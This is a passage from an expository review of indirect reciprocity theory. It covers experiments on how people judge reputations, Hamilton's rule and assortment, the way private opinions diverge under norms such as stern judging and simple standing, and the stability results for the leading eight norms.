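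Later experiments found more use of second-order information. In 2005 the economists Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels varied what donors could learn about a recipient. When helping was expensive, donors who learned the recipient's last act cooperated more than donors who learned nothing. Also telling donors how the recipient's previous partner had behaved increased cooperation further, whether helping was cheap or expensive. This suggests at least some people can use the context of an act when they have it.

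Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, found that participants sought information about the people a recipient had previously helped or refused. They tended to help recipients who had refused the selfish and to withhold help from those who had refused the helpful, so on average they rewarded justified refusals. But individuals differed widely. Many considered only what the recipient had done, while a substantial minority consistently also considered whom he had done it to. An experiment's average result can therefore resemble standing even if many participants use image scoring.

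In most theoretical models, an observer uses all the information the rule calls for. Research Outreach's *Social dilemmas reveal selective inattention in indirect reciprocity* describes a 2018 online experiment in which Isamu Okada and colleagues tested this assumption. In the experiment, 152 university students played more than 50 rounds of a helping game. Before deciding whether to help, a donor could look up how the recipient had acted in the previous five rounds and how the people the recipient had dealt with had acted. Earlier experiments had usually made participants look at the recipient's own acts first, but here they could start with either.

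Donors in Okada's study based their decision on whether the recipient had helped people of good reputation. How he had treated people of bad reputation had no significant influence. Students who first saw that his partners had bad reputations often did not look up his own acts at all. Okada sees this as support for the staying norm, under which an encounter with a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged.

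Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked participants to judge donors in everyday scenarios instead of observing whom the participants themselves helped. Participants were neutral about a donor who refused to help a bad person and approved of one who helped a bad person. Stern judging matches neither judgment, since it rates the refusal as good and the help as bad. Image scoring matches the approval of help but rates the refusal as bad.

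L1 comes closest to these answers, if a neutral judgement means leaving the donor's reputation unchanged. Under L1, helping is always good and refusing a good recipient is always bad, but refusing a bad recipient keeps a good donor good and a bad donor bad. L1 also did best in the grouped populations of Murase and Hilbe's 2024 simulations, and they cite an experiment in which people approved of helping bad group members. But evidence from infants may conflict with L1. Santos and colleagues mention research in which infants as young as five months preferred characters who harmed those who had hindered others, and they regard this preference as a trace of stern judging.

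One plausible reason people often judge the act alone is that standing is difficult to apply to a list of past acts. To decide whether Dan was right to refuse Eve, Cleo has to know whether Eve was good. That may depend on whether Eve was right to refuse Frank, and so on. In models of public assessment, everyone can see Eve's reputation, so Cleo needs to look no further. The students in Okada's experiment had only records of acts and had to work out reputations for themselves. Research Outreach reports that people given the choice prefer simpler information about others.

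Image scoring, the simpler rule, is also right most of the time. In the 60/20/20 population, under the stricter version of standing, defectors always stay bad. They make 20% of all decisions and refuse every time, while discriminators' refusals to help them make up another 12%. An observer who judged a single act by image scoring would be wrong only about that 12%. With 5% defectors and 75% discriminators, he would be wrong about fewer than 4% of acts. But these errors are concentrated among refusals, and in the first population three refusals in eight come from discriminators. An observer who rarely sees a refusal may not notice the errors, but they damage the reputations of discriminators whose refusals were justified.

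Differences between individuals may also be stable. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) presents a model in which every cooperative equilibrium contains several strategies that reflect different moral judgements. In the paper's laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants played strategies from the predicted set.

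## Whether indirect reciprocity works by assortment between cooperators

An assessment rule affects cooperation by determining who receives help. Some biologists think every explanation of altruism is ultimately about who receives help. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, argue that an altruistic strategy spreads only if its carriers receive enough extra help to make up for the help they give. This tendency of carriers to receive more help is called assortment. Relatives can produce it by living close together, and even strangers who meet at random can produce it by treating people according to their past behaviour. On this view, reputation is one of many sources of assortment.

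### Queller's form of Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule states that altruism between relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is relatedness. William Hamilton at first took r to measure common descent, and later any tendency of similar genotypes to interact. In 1985 the biologist David Queller replaced the partner's genotype with the partner's behaviour. In Fletcher and Zwick's notation, a trait then spreads if

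Cov(G, P<sub>O</sub>)b > Cov(G, P<sub>A</sub>)c.

G is 1 for individuals who carry the trait and 0 for the rest, P<sub>O</sub> is how often others help an individual, and P<sub>A</sub> is how often that individual helps. A covariance measures how closely two quantities vary together. With only two types in the population, the rule simplifies to

b × (extra help carriers receive) > c × (extra help carriers give),

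where "extra" means compared with non-carriers. The extra help received divided by the extra help given takes the place of r.

Fletcher and Zwick apply the rule to tit for tat, the strategy of helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last act. Suppose that half of a population plays tit for tat and half always defects, that random pairs play ten rounds, and that b = 4 and c = 1. A tit-for-tat player receives help ten times from another tit-for-tat player and never from a defector, an average of 5 times. The player gives help ten times to another tit-for-tat player and once to a defector, an average of 5.5 times. A defector gives no help and receives it 0.5 times on average. Compared with a defector, a tit-for-tat player gains 4 × 4.5 = 18 from the extra help received and loses 5.5 from the extra help given, so tit for tat spreads. Hamilton's own versions of the rule do not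 predict this, because r is zero when pairs form at random.

In this version, b is the benefit carriers receive, which need not equal the benefit they provide. In one of Fletcher and Zwick's simulations, members of one species gave up 2 to provide members of another species with only 1.5. The behaviour still spread, because the help they got from the other species was worth 5. Indirect reciprocity also separates the help a person gives from the help he gets, since they involve different people.

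### Interaction environments

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, state the same requirement for groups. Each cooperator in a group of N pays c to add b to a common pool, which all N members share equally. A player's interaction environment is the cooperation that comes from the other members of his group. Let e<sub>C</sub> be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's N − 1 companions, and e<sub>D</sub> the average number among a defector's. Cooperators earn more than defectors if

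e<sub>C</sub> − e<sub>D</sub> > cN/b − 1.

With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of five, cooperation spreads only if a cooperator's companions include, on average, at least 0.67 more cooperators than a defector's. If groups form at random in a large population, the two averages are equal and cooperation declines. If every group contains only one type, a cooperator has four cooperating companions (e<sub>C</sub> = 4) and a defector has none (e<sub>D</sub> = 0), so cooperation spreads. Within any mixed group, defectors do better than cooperators because a defector has one more cooperator among his companions. Cooperators can do better only on average across all groups.

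When behaviour is conditional, e<sub>C</sub> and e<sub>D</sub> count helpful acts instead of cooperators. Fletcher and Doebeli use a thought experiment to show that helpers need not share a gene with those they help. Each of two different genes causes a bacterium to make an enzyme that benefits its partner. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of one gene with a carrier of the other, and pairs non-producers with each other. Both genes spread, even though carriers never help a bacterium with the same gene.

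### Applying the rule to reputation

Fletcher and Zwick list reputation among the sources of assortment, but their worked examples are direct reciprocity and cooperation between species. Queller's rule can be applied to the donation game. In a large population of discriminators who are all good, each gives and receives help once per round. A rare defector gives none and receives it with probability 1 − q, where q is the probability that a donor knows his reputation. The residents receive q more help than the defector and give 1 more. The ratio of these differences, q, takes the place of relatedness in Queller's rule, although nobody in this population is related. The rule becomes bq > c, the basic condition for indirect reciprocity.

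This ratio, unlike the relatedness of two siblings, depends on what the rest of the population does. Under image scoring, if discriminators make up a share p of the population and everyone else defects, the ratio is pq. At q = 0.5, it is 0.5 when nearly everyone discriminates and 0.05 when one person in ten does. Setting bpq > c gives p > c/(bq), which matches the threshold share of discriminators in the 1998 model.

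Adding unconditional cooperators makes the assortment harder to interpret. The following figures compare discriminators with each of the other types in the population of 60% discriminators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and full information.

| Assessment rule | Discriminators compared with | Extra help received | Extra help given | Difference in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
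| **Image scoring** | Defectors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Image scoring** | Unconditional cooperators | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Simple standing** | Defectors | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| **Simple standing** | Unconditional cooperators | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

Image scoring directs help towards helpful people, but unconditional cooperators get the most of it. Under simple standing, discriminators earn more than defectors because they receive more help. They receive exactly as much help as unconditional cooperators, and earn more than those cooperators only because they give less.

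Comparing discriminators with everyone else combined can hide changes among the other types. Under image scoring, unconditional cooperators and defectors as a group give help with probability 0.5 and receive it with probability 0.5, as discriminators do, so both covariances in Queller's rule are zero. The rule correctly predicts that the discriminators' share will stay at 60% for the moment, but this comparison doesn't show that unconditional cooperators are replacing defectors.

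### Cheats who usually follow the norm

A player can also cheat occasionally instead of refusing everybody. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, studied players who follow one of the leading eight norms but sometimes refuse to help whatever the recipient's reputation. The population discovers each such refusal with a fixed probability, p<sub>dis</sub>. When other errors are negligible, an honest population can resist players who cheat a little if

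bp<sub>dis</sub> > c.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta call this a Hamilton-like rule, with the probability of discovery in place of relatedness. Discovery differs from the knowledge that q measures, because everybody learns of a refusal or nobody does, whereas in the basic model each donor separately may or may not know a defector's reputation. The inequality is the same because in both cases a refusal saves c but, with some probability, forfeits b.

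Cheating is harder to stop once it is established. If residents cheat with probability x, simple standing and stern judging require p<sub>dis</sub> to exceed c/(b(1 − x)). With b = 3 and c = 1, the requirement rises from 33% in an honest population to 42% when residents cheat a fifth of the time and 67% when they cheat half of the time. This is because a good reputation brings less help when the people who should reward it are also cheating. The staying and judging norms are less sensitive to existing cheating and require 50% at x = 0.5. If discovery is rarer than the norm requires, cheating increases until everybody defects.

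### Assorted help and assorted partners

In the basic model, discriminators meet defectors as often as anyone else does but treat them differently from cooperators, so the assortment is in who receives help, not in who meets whom. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020) accordingly models assortment and indirect reciprocity separately. In that paper, assortment is a higher chance of meeting one's own type, and indirect reciprocity is a chance of recognising a defector and refusing to help.

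The difference matters even if the two effects are equally strong. Suppose first that helpers help everyone they meet, and that half of all encounters are between players of the same type and the rest are random. Then suppose instead that all encounters are random, but helpers recognise defectors half of the time and can refuse to help them without losing their good reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers' payoffs exceed defectors' by the following amounts per round.

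| Share of helpers | Lead if partners are assorted | Lead if helpers recognise defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Assortment and recognition favour helping under the same condition only when almost everyone is a helper. Assortment can explain how cooperation starts, while recognition can only protect it once it is common. Recognition does, however, reduce the assortment needed at the start. Very rare helpers who recognise no one can spread only if more than a third of their encounters are with other helpers. If they recognise half of the defectors, a fifth is enough. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, suggest that indirect reciprocity probably began among close kin, where helpers would already have tended to meet other helpers.

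Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, object to combining the two effects in a single measure. In their model, pairs play many rounds, and each player prefers either to help or to refuse. With probability ρ, called responsiveness, a player ignores this preference and copies the partner's last act. With probability r a player meets someone with the same preference, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Helpers then spread if

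b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

Exchanging the values of relatedness and responsiveness leaves the condition unchanged, but their effects don't simply add up. If both are 0.5, b/c has to exceed 1.25, whereas 1/(r + ρ) would require it to exceed only 1. The requirement is higher because players who respond to helpful relatives also give more help themselves, and so bear the cost c more often. In groups of three or more, the combination also brings a benefit, because third parties may respond to a relative's help by helping the carrier.

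Van Cleve and Akçay argue that Fletcher and Doebeli's method gets this wrong because it counts the help cooperators receive through responsiveness but subtracts the full cost of helping from every cooperator. With unrelated partners who copy each other 40% of the time, cooperation succeeds only if b/c exceeds 2.5. Fletcher and Doebeli's method gives a threshold of 3.5, so it would wrongly predict that cooperation fails at b = 3 and c = 1.

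Queller's rule avoids this error because it also counts the help that carriers give. In Van Cleve and Akçay's model, players who prefer to help receive (r + ρ)/(1 + ρ) more help than the others and give (1 + rρ)/(1 + ρ) more. Dividing the first by the second reproduces their condition. Their objection therefore applies to Fletcher and Doebeli's simpler accounting but not to the rule that Fletcher and Zwick use.

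The same ratio can still have different causes. A value of 0.4 could come from relatedness of 0.4, from responsiveness of 0.4, or from about 0.21 of each. With unrelated partners, Van Cleve and Akçay's condition reduces to ρ > c/b, which suggests that q is closer to responsiveness than to relatedness, even though it takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. But the parallel is loose, because players in their model respond to their own partners and not to what third parties have done.

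### Whether the condition explains anything

In the donation game, a player's payoff is b times the help he receives minus c times the help he gives. Queller's rule therefore holds whenever carriers earn more than non-carriers and fails whenever they earn less. Birch and Okasha (2015) similarly describe the general version of Hamilton's rule as always true. Such a rule also applies to indirect reciprocity, but it cannot predict whether a particular assessment rule will sustain cooperation. One has to work out everybody's reputation to find that discriminators receive help with probability 0.5 under image scoring and 0.8 under simple standing, and the payoffs then follow without any reference to assortment. *A rule is not a rule if it changes* (2011) raises the related objection that Queller's rule needs a translation step.

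Fletcher and Zwick's own analysis shows that the same result can be described without assortment. In the tit-for-tat example, they also treat the ten rounds as a single interaction in which two tit-for-tat players earn a bonus of 27 for cooperating with each other. This description gives the same condition for tit for tat to spread. An observer who saw only who was paired with whom and their total earnings could not tell which description was right.

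Assortment can also be absent when reputation is working perfectly. Without defectors or mistakes, discriminators and unconditional cooperators fare equally well, so there is no assortment between them. Discriminators protect such a population through how they would treat a defector if one appeared, which cannot be inferred from the help people actually receive.

Fletcher and Doebeli partly concede the point about explanation. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't specify what produces assortment, and they regard finding the mechanisms as the real problem of altruism. Their best defence is that a general requirement keeps biologists from treating two ways of counting the same benefit as two different causes. Counting a benefit when it leaves the donor rather than when it reaches the recipient, for example, doesn't change why the behaviour spreads. The requirement also helps diagnose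 failures, such as the flaw in image scoring, which lies in who gets the extra help. One couldn't learn that from the general statement that reputation rewards helpfulness.

Indirect reciprocity depends on assortment in the help individuals receive, at least for keeping defectors out, but it doesn't require cooperators to meet each other more often. The assessment rule, the available information and the mixture of strategies determine the amount of assortment, and the theory of indirect reciprocity is mostly about these three factors.

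### When people choose their partners

Cooperators meet each other more often under reputation-based partner choice, which Roberts and colleagues distinguish from indirect reciprocity. People first build reputations by helping, then choose partners by reputation for a relationship that benefits both sides. Helpful people tend to choose one another. Each loses something by helping in the first stage but recovers it if the relationship is beneficial enough.

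Roberts and colleagues write that any form of cooperation requires cooperators to interact more with other cooperators, through discrimination in reciprocity and assortative choice in partner choice. Taken literally, this is true only of partner choice, since discrimination leaves encounters random. In indirect reciprocity, a third party also gives up c to reward a helper, whereas someone who chooses a helpful partner gains from the choice, which makes it much easier to explain.

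Partner choice also avoids the difficulty with justified refusals. People can help everybody in the first stage to show that they are able or willing to cooperate, without checking whether each recipient deserves it. Partner choice can therefore explain gifts to charity, where the recipient has no record of helping. Unlike indirect reciprocity, it also predicts that people will compete to appear generous.

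Experiments provide some support for partner choice. In several two-stage studies that Roberts and colleagues review, participants contributed more when others could see their contributions, and even more when they knew others would be choosing partners. Those who contributed more got more profitable partnerships. One experiment suggested that partner choice gives people a stronger incentive to build a reputation than indirect reciprocity does. Roberts and colleagues also doubt that indirect reciprocity explains much cooperation in large, fluid societies, where people are unlikely to know the reputation of someone they will meet only once.

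Public ratings weaken this argument because they supply that information. But eBay, a standard example of indirect reciprocity, also has features of partner choice: buyers use ratings to decide whom to deal with, and they expect to gain from the sale. However, a buyer and seller may trade only once, whereas Roberts and colleagues mainly have lasting relationships in mind. If a relationship lasts, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation within it, and reputation is needed only to bring the partners together. That leaves indirect reciprocity to explain costly help between people who neither choose each other nor expect to meet again.

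## How private opinions drift apart

Discriminators can direct help towards one another only if they broadly agree about who is good. Under public assessment they always agree, even when the shared opinion is mistaken. Under private assessment, two people who apply the same rule can reach opposite conclusions about the same act, and one disagreement then leads to others. Under stern judging, people's opinions of one another end up unrelated to how anyone behaves.

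### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a community follows stern judging and everyone considers everyone else good. Ana helps Ben, but Dan misperceives the act and concludes that Ana is bad. The next time she needs his help, he refuses and considers the refusal justified. Cleo still thinks Ana is good, so when she sees Dan refuse, she concludes that he is bad. Cleo and Dan now disagree about Dan as well as about Ana.

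The mistake spreads even if Dan never meets Ana again. When Frank helps Ana, everyone else approves, but Dan sees Frank helping a bad person, which is bad under stern judging. Dan will refuse Frank too, and other people will think worse of Dan for it. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) note in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that disagreements about a person multiply because they affect how observers interpret that person's later encounters.

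How far a disagreement spreads depends on the assessment rule. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient, watch the same donor deal with that recipient, and make no further mistakes. They then judge the donor as follows.

| Assessment rule | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Both think the donor is good | Both think the donor is bad |
| **Simple standing** | Both think the donor is good | They disagree |
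| **Stern judging** | They disagree | They disagree |

Two observers who disagree about a recipient's reputation may then disagree about the donor, depending on the rule they use to judge. Under image scoring, the disagreement never spreads to the donor, because the recipient's reputation doesn't count. Under simple standing, it spreads only when the donor refuses to help, which is rare while most people are good. Under stern judging, it spreads whether the donor helps or refuses.

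### An illustration with independent opinions

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes a large community in which everyone is a discriminator, everyone uses the same assessment rule, and nobody who intends to help fails. It also assumes that opinions are independent, so knowing what Cleo thinks of Eve doesn't help predict what Dan thinks of her. According to *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013), independence is a valid approximation if very few people observe each act.

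Let p be the share of all opinions that are good. A donor thinks the recipient is good with probability p, and helps in that case. An observer also thinks the recipient is good with probability p, whatever the donor thinks. Before any assessment errors, the share of good opinions after the next act is then

- p under image scoring, because the observer approves whenever the donor helps;
- p² + (1 − p)² under stern judging, because the observer approves whenever he and the donor have the same opinion of the recipient;
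- 1 − p(1 − p) under simple standing, because the observer disapproves only if the donor refuses someone the observer thinks is good.

If observers assign the wrong reputation 1% of the time, a rule that would otherwise make a share f of opinions good makes a share 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) good. At this error rate, if every opinion starts out good and is updated once per round, p changes as follows.

| Assessment rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Long run |
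|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| **Simple standing** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| **Stern judging** | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If assessment were public, the share of good opinions would stay at 0.99 under both simple standing and stern judging. Discriminators would do only what everyone approves of, so only the latest errors would create bad reputations. When assessment is private, the share of bad opinions under stern judging roughly doubles in each early round, because a bad opinion can lead to disapproval whether its holder is the donor or the observer.

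Simple standing does much better, but 9% of opinions are still bad in the long run, nine times the error rate. The share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate, so even if observers made a hundred times fewer errors, about 1% of opinions would still be bad.

Under image scoring, p also ends at one half, but because errors accumulate rather than because observers disagree. The errors accumulate slowly because refusing to help damages a person's reputation even when the refusal is justified. Judgments don't depend on the recipient's reputation, so the result is the same under public and private assessment. It takes about 34 rounds for p to fall to 0.75.

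These averages don't show an important difference between image scoring and stern judging. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators and a rare player of each of the other types earn the following long-run payoffs per round.

| Assessment rule | Discriminator | Rare unconditional cooperator | Rare defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| **Simple standing** | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.30 |
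| **Stern judging** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Under stern judging, half of the community thinks well of any given person, whatever that person does. Everyone therefore receives the same amount of help, and defectors do best because they give none. Under image scoring and simple standing, people can still identify defectors, but unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators. With simple standing and public assessment, discriminators would earn 1.98, or 0.01 more than unconditional cooperators. Under private assessment they earn 0.15 less than unconditional cooperators, because discriminators lose the good opinion of everyone who disagrees with one of their refusals, while unconditional cooperators never refuse anybody.

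### When many people see the same act

Assuming independence exaggerates disagreement if people often watch the same acts. Uchida and Sasaki analyzed stern judging without this assumption. In their model, a proportion q of a large population observes each act, each observer has a fixed probability of misjudging it, and donors sometimes fail to help when they intend to.

An image matrix records opinions, with a row for each observer and a column for each person observed. The average entry depends on how often two people both think well of a third. That in turn depends on how often three people all think well of a fourth, but the terms for three people cancel, so no further equations are needed. The result is a quadratic equation with one solution above 1, which is impossible for a proportion, and another at exactly one half.

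In the long run, therefore, half of all opinions are good if observers ever miss an act or misjudge one. The only exception is a population in which everyone sees every act and judges it correctly. If donors in such a population fail 1% of the time, 99% of opinions are good.

Uchida and Sasaki also simulated 100 people who each saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1% of those they saw. Everyone began with a good opinion of everyone else. After 50 acts, people still agreed about almost everybody. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per person, the image matrix was completely disordered.

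They attribute the collapse to the lack of any way to repair a disagreement, and write that two observers who disagree about someone will go on disagreeing whatever that person does. This is slightly too strong, because two observers who disagree about Dan will agree about him again once they have both watched him deal with somebody they agree about. But if he deals with somebody they disagree about, they will disagree about him even if they agreed before. These effects cancel on average, so the observers come to disagree about different people but not about fewer, and errors add new disagreements. If both observers see every act and each misjudges 1% of them, they disagree about a quarter of the community after about 17 rounds and eventually about half of it.

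Simple standing benefits much more from shared observation. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) introduced a method for calculating the distribution of opinions instead of only the average. They define a person's goodness as the share of the population that thinks he is good. In their model, everyone observes every act, so a donor's new goodness depends on whether he helped and on the recipient's goodness. They follow these changes until the distribution settles, which gives the long-run result without simulating every pair of people.

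Under simple standing with a 1% assessment error and no failed attempts to help, their formulas divide the population into three main groups:

- About 98% of people are good in the eyes of 99% of the population. They helped the last time they were donors, and simple standing approves of helping anyone.
- About 1% are good in the eyes of only 2%. They refused someone whom almost everyone else considered good, usually because of their own earlier mistake.
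- About 1% are good in the eyes of 97%. They refused one of the unpopular people in the second group, and almost everyone considered this justified.

On average, 98% of opinions are favorable, compared with 91% in the illustration. Observers who have watched the same unpopular person usually agree that he is bad, so they excuse a refusal to help him. If opinions were independent, most observers would think he was good and blame the person who refused.

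The method also confirms the difference between image scoring and stern judging. On average, half of all opinions are good under both rules. Under image scoring, almost everyone sees the same half of the people as good and the other half as bad, so they largely agree on whom to refuse. Under stern judging, opinion about each person is evenly divided.

### Selection among the leading eight

So far everyone in the population has followed the same rule. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues examined whether the leading eight could persist when players were free to abandon them. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other player had a 90% chance of learning it. Anyone who learned of an act mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, 5% of the time.

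The first test used fixed populations of 90, divided equally among followers of one of the eight norms, unconditional cooperators and defectors. After two million encounters, followers of L3 (simple standing) and L4 thought that 31% of defectors were good. The figure was 42% for L5 and 50% for L6 (stern judging). All four norms let defectors gain good reputations by refusing to help each other. Followers of L8 came to think that everyone was bad.

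In a separate analysis, everyone started with a good opinion of everyone else, except that one player thought badly of one other. Some norms always led the population back to complete agreement, while others could leave everyone with a bad opinion of everyone else. Populations using L6 or L8 were the least likely to recover and took the longest when they did. Those using L2 always recovered, but sometimes so slowly that new errors would have occurred in the meantime.

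The evolutionary simulations used populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy players who earned more. New strategies appeared so rarely that each either died out or took over before the next arrived. The table gives the probability that a single newcomer's strategy would take over in three important cases. A strategy that did exactly as well as the existing one would take over 2% of the time.

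| Norm | Unconditional cooperator replaces the norm | Defector replaces the norm | Norm replaces defectors | Share of time population follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 9.7% | under 0.1% | 4.3% | 30.0% |
| **L2, consistent standing** | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 89.1% |
| **L3, simple standing** | 9.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| **L4** | 12.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
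| **L5** | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| **L6, stern judging** | under 0.1% | 40.1% | under 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **L7, staying** | 15.2% | under 0.1% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| **L8, judging** | under 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

The populations spent almost all of the remaining time defecting. Followers of L8 thought everyone was bad, so they never helped anyone. L8 survived only because this made it indistinguishable from defection.

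With L1 and L7, the populations cycled from the norm to unconditional cooperators, then to defectors, and eventually back to the norm. Only L2 persisted most of the time. Under L2, a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient, which limits the spread of unconditional cooperators. A bad donor can restore his reputation by helping anyone, whereas under stern judging he has to refuse bad recipients.

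Even L2 did not produce full cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observing an act, average cooperation usually stayed below 70%. Raising the benefit did not solve this, because a high enough benefit allowed unconditional cooperators to invade. In further simulations, players whose norm differed from L2 in a single entry could sometimes invade too.

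Players in these simulations never discuss what they have seen. Hilbe and colleagues suggest some norms that fail here could sustain full cooperation if people shared and discussed their information.

### Which norms are stable

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) used their method to test the stability of all 16 assessment rules up to the second order. Every player was a discriminator, but rare players could use a different assessment rule from everyone else.

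Only three of the 16 rules can be evolutionarily stable. One rates everybody as bad, which amounts to defection, and is stable whatever the benefit. Shunning, which counts only helping good recipients as good, is stable within a narrow range of benefits but produces hardly any cooperation. The third, simple standing, produces nearly full cooperation when errors are rare.

Simple standing is also stable only if the benefit is neither too small nor too large. With a 10% assessment error, it is stable at b/c = 3, but players who use image scoring can invade when b/c is 1.1 or less, and players who approve of everybody can invade when it is 20 or more. The stable range widens as errors become rarer. Players who condemn everyone can invade stern judging at any benefit and any error rate, because they receive as much help as its followers and give less.

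In a second paper from 2023, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extended the method to third-order norms by also tracking each person's opinion of themselves. They tested each of the leading eight against unconditional cooperators and defectors. The results depended mainly on how a norm judges people who help bad recipients.

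| Norms | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Cooperation when errors are rare | Stable against both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, L3, L4, L7** | Good | Varies | Nearly full | If b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| **L2, L5** | Bad | Good | About 80% | Over a wider range of b/c |
| **L6, stern judging** | Bad | Bad | 50% | Never |
| **L8, judging** | Bad | Bad | Below 50% | Only if b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

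When a good donor helps a recipient about whom observers disagree, all the observers approve of the donor under L1, L3, L4 and L7, but the disagreement spreads to him under the other four norms. L2 and L5 limit the spread because everyone considers a bad donor good once he helps, whatever they think of the recipient. Under L6 and L8, observers also disagree about a bad donor who helps such a recipient.

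The same judgement affects how well a norm resists unconditional cooperators. L2 and L5 penalise them for helping bad recipients, while the four more cooperative norms don't. Suppose that observers make errors at a small rate e and that attempts to help never fail. Under L1, L3, L4 or L7, an unconditional cooperator gives help 2e more often than a follower of the norm, because followers refuse people whom they consider bad. He also receives help e more often, because nobody blames him for refusing. He therefore does better than the norm's followers if

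be > 2ce,

or b > 2c. The error rate cancels, so making observers more accurate reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

This limit of 2 is compatible with the earlier result that simple standing can be stable at b/c = 3, because the two papers consider different invaders. In the earlier result, the invader intends to approve of everybody but makes assessment errors like anyone else, so he sometimes refuses help by mistake and loses his good reputation. In the paper that gives the limit of 2, he helps everybody without forming an opinion. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate, a follower of simple standing earns about 1.96 per round, compared with 1.95 for the player who approves of everybody and 1.97 for the player who never looks. Simple standing therefore resists indiscriminate approval better than indiscriminate help.

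### Why the simulations and the stability analysis differ

Hilbe and colleagues found that simple standing almost disappeared, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that it could be stable. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to what each study measured. A stability analysis assumes that a norm is already common, whereas the proportion of time a simulated population spends with a norm also depends on how easily the norm can replace defection.

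L5 was hard to displace in the simulations, as the stability analysis suggests. A single unconditional cooperator or defector had less than a 0.1% chance of taking over a population that used it. But a single L5 player was even less likely to take over a population of defectors, and populations that could use L5 spent 99.5% of their time defecting. By contrast, unconditional cooperators could invade L1, but L1 had a 4.3% chance of replacing defectors, so it could return repeatedly.

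The two studies' results for simple standing agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hilbe and colleagues set the benefit at five times the cost, well above the limit of 2 that applies when errors are rare. In their simulations, unconditional cooperators replaced simple standing, as expected above that limit, and defectors could not replace it directly. But once defectors had replaced the unconditional cooperators, simple standing had almost no chance of returning. The same obstacle appeared in Murase and Hilbe's 2024 simulations of undivided populations.

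Chance also matters more in the simulations. In a population of 50, a strategy can spread even if it earns slightly less than the others, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's method assumes a population so large that the strategy with the higher payoff always gains. Their results are therefore more informative about whether a large community that already cooperates can continue to do so, and Hilbe and colleagues' about whether a small one can recover after cooperation has broken down. Stern judging fails in both cases, although it succeeds when assessment is public.

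## Assessment rules that tolerate disagreement

People who disagree about someone's reputation could compare what they have seen, or an institution could publish one verdict for everybody. Theorists have also looked for solutions that need neither and change only how observers judge others or how donors treat people they think badly of. Most of these solutions make people more forgiving, which protects misjudged cooperators but also people who did refuse to help.

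### Generosity in acting and in judging

In direct reciprocity, players can recover from mistakes by occasionally helping someone who has refused them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* adds two versions of this idea to the leading eight. With action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when they would normally refuse. With assessment generosity, an observer sometimes forms a good opinion when they would normally form a bad one.

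One set of simulations had 90 players, with equal numbers of L1 followers, unconditional cooperators and defectors. Observers misperceived 5% of acts, and L1 followers were generous 5% of the time.

| | L1 followers' opinions of each other that are bad | L1 followers' opinions of defectors that are good |
|---|---|---|
| **No generosity** | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| **Action generosity** | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| **Assessment generosity** | 12.5% | 13.9% |

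Assessment generosity made L1 followers think better of defectors and worse of one another. If Dan privately forgives a defector, he sees Cleo's refusal to help that defector as unjustified and thinks badly of her. Action generosity doesn't cause this problem because other people can see the help.

Neither action generosity nor assessment generosity helped much once strategies could spread. With b = 5 and c = 1, and without generosity, populations that could use L1 spent 66% of the time defecting. This rose to 67% with action generosity and 79% with assessment generosity. Action generosity helped only L7, whose share rose from 24% to 27%.

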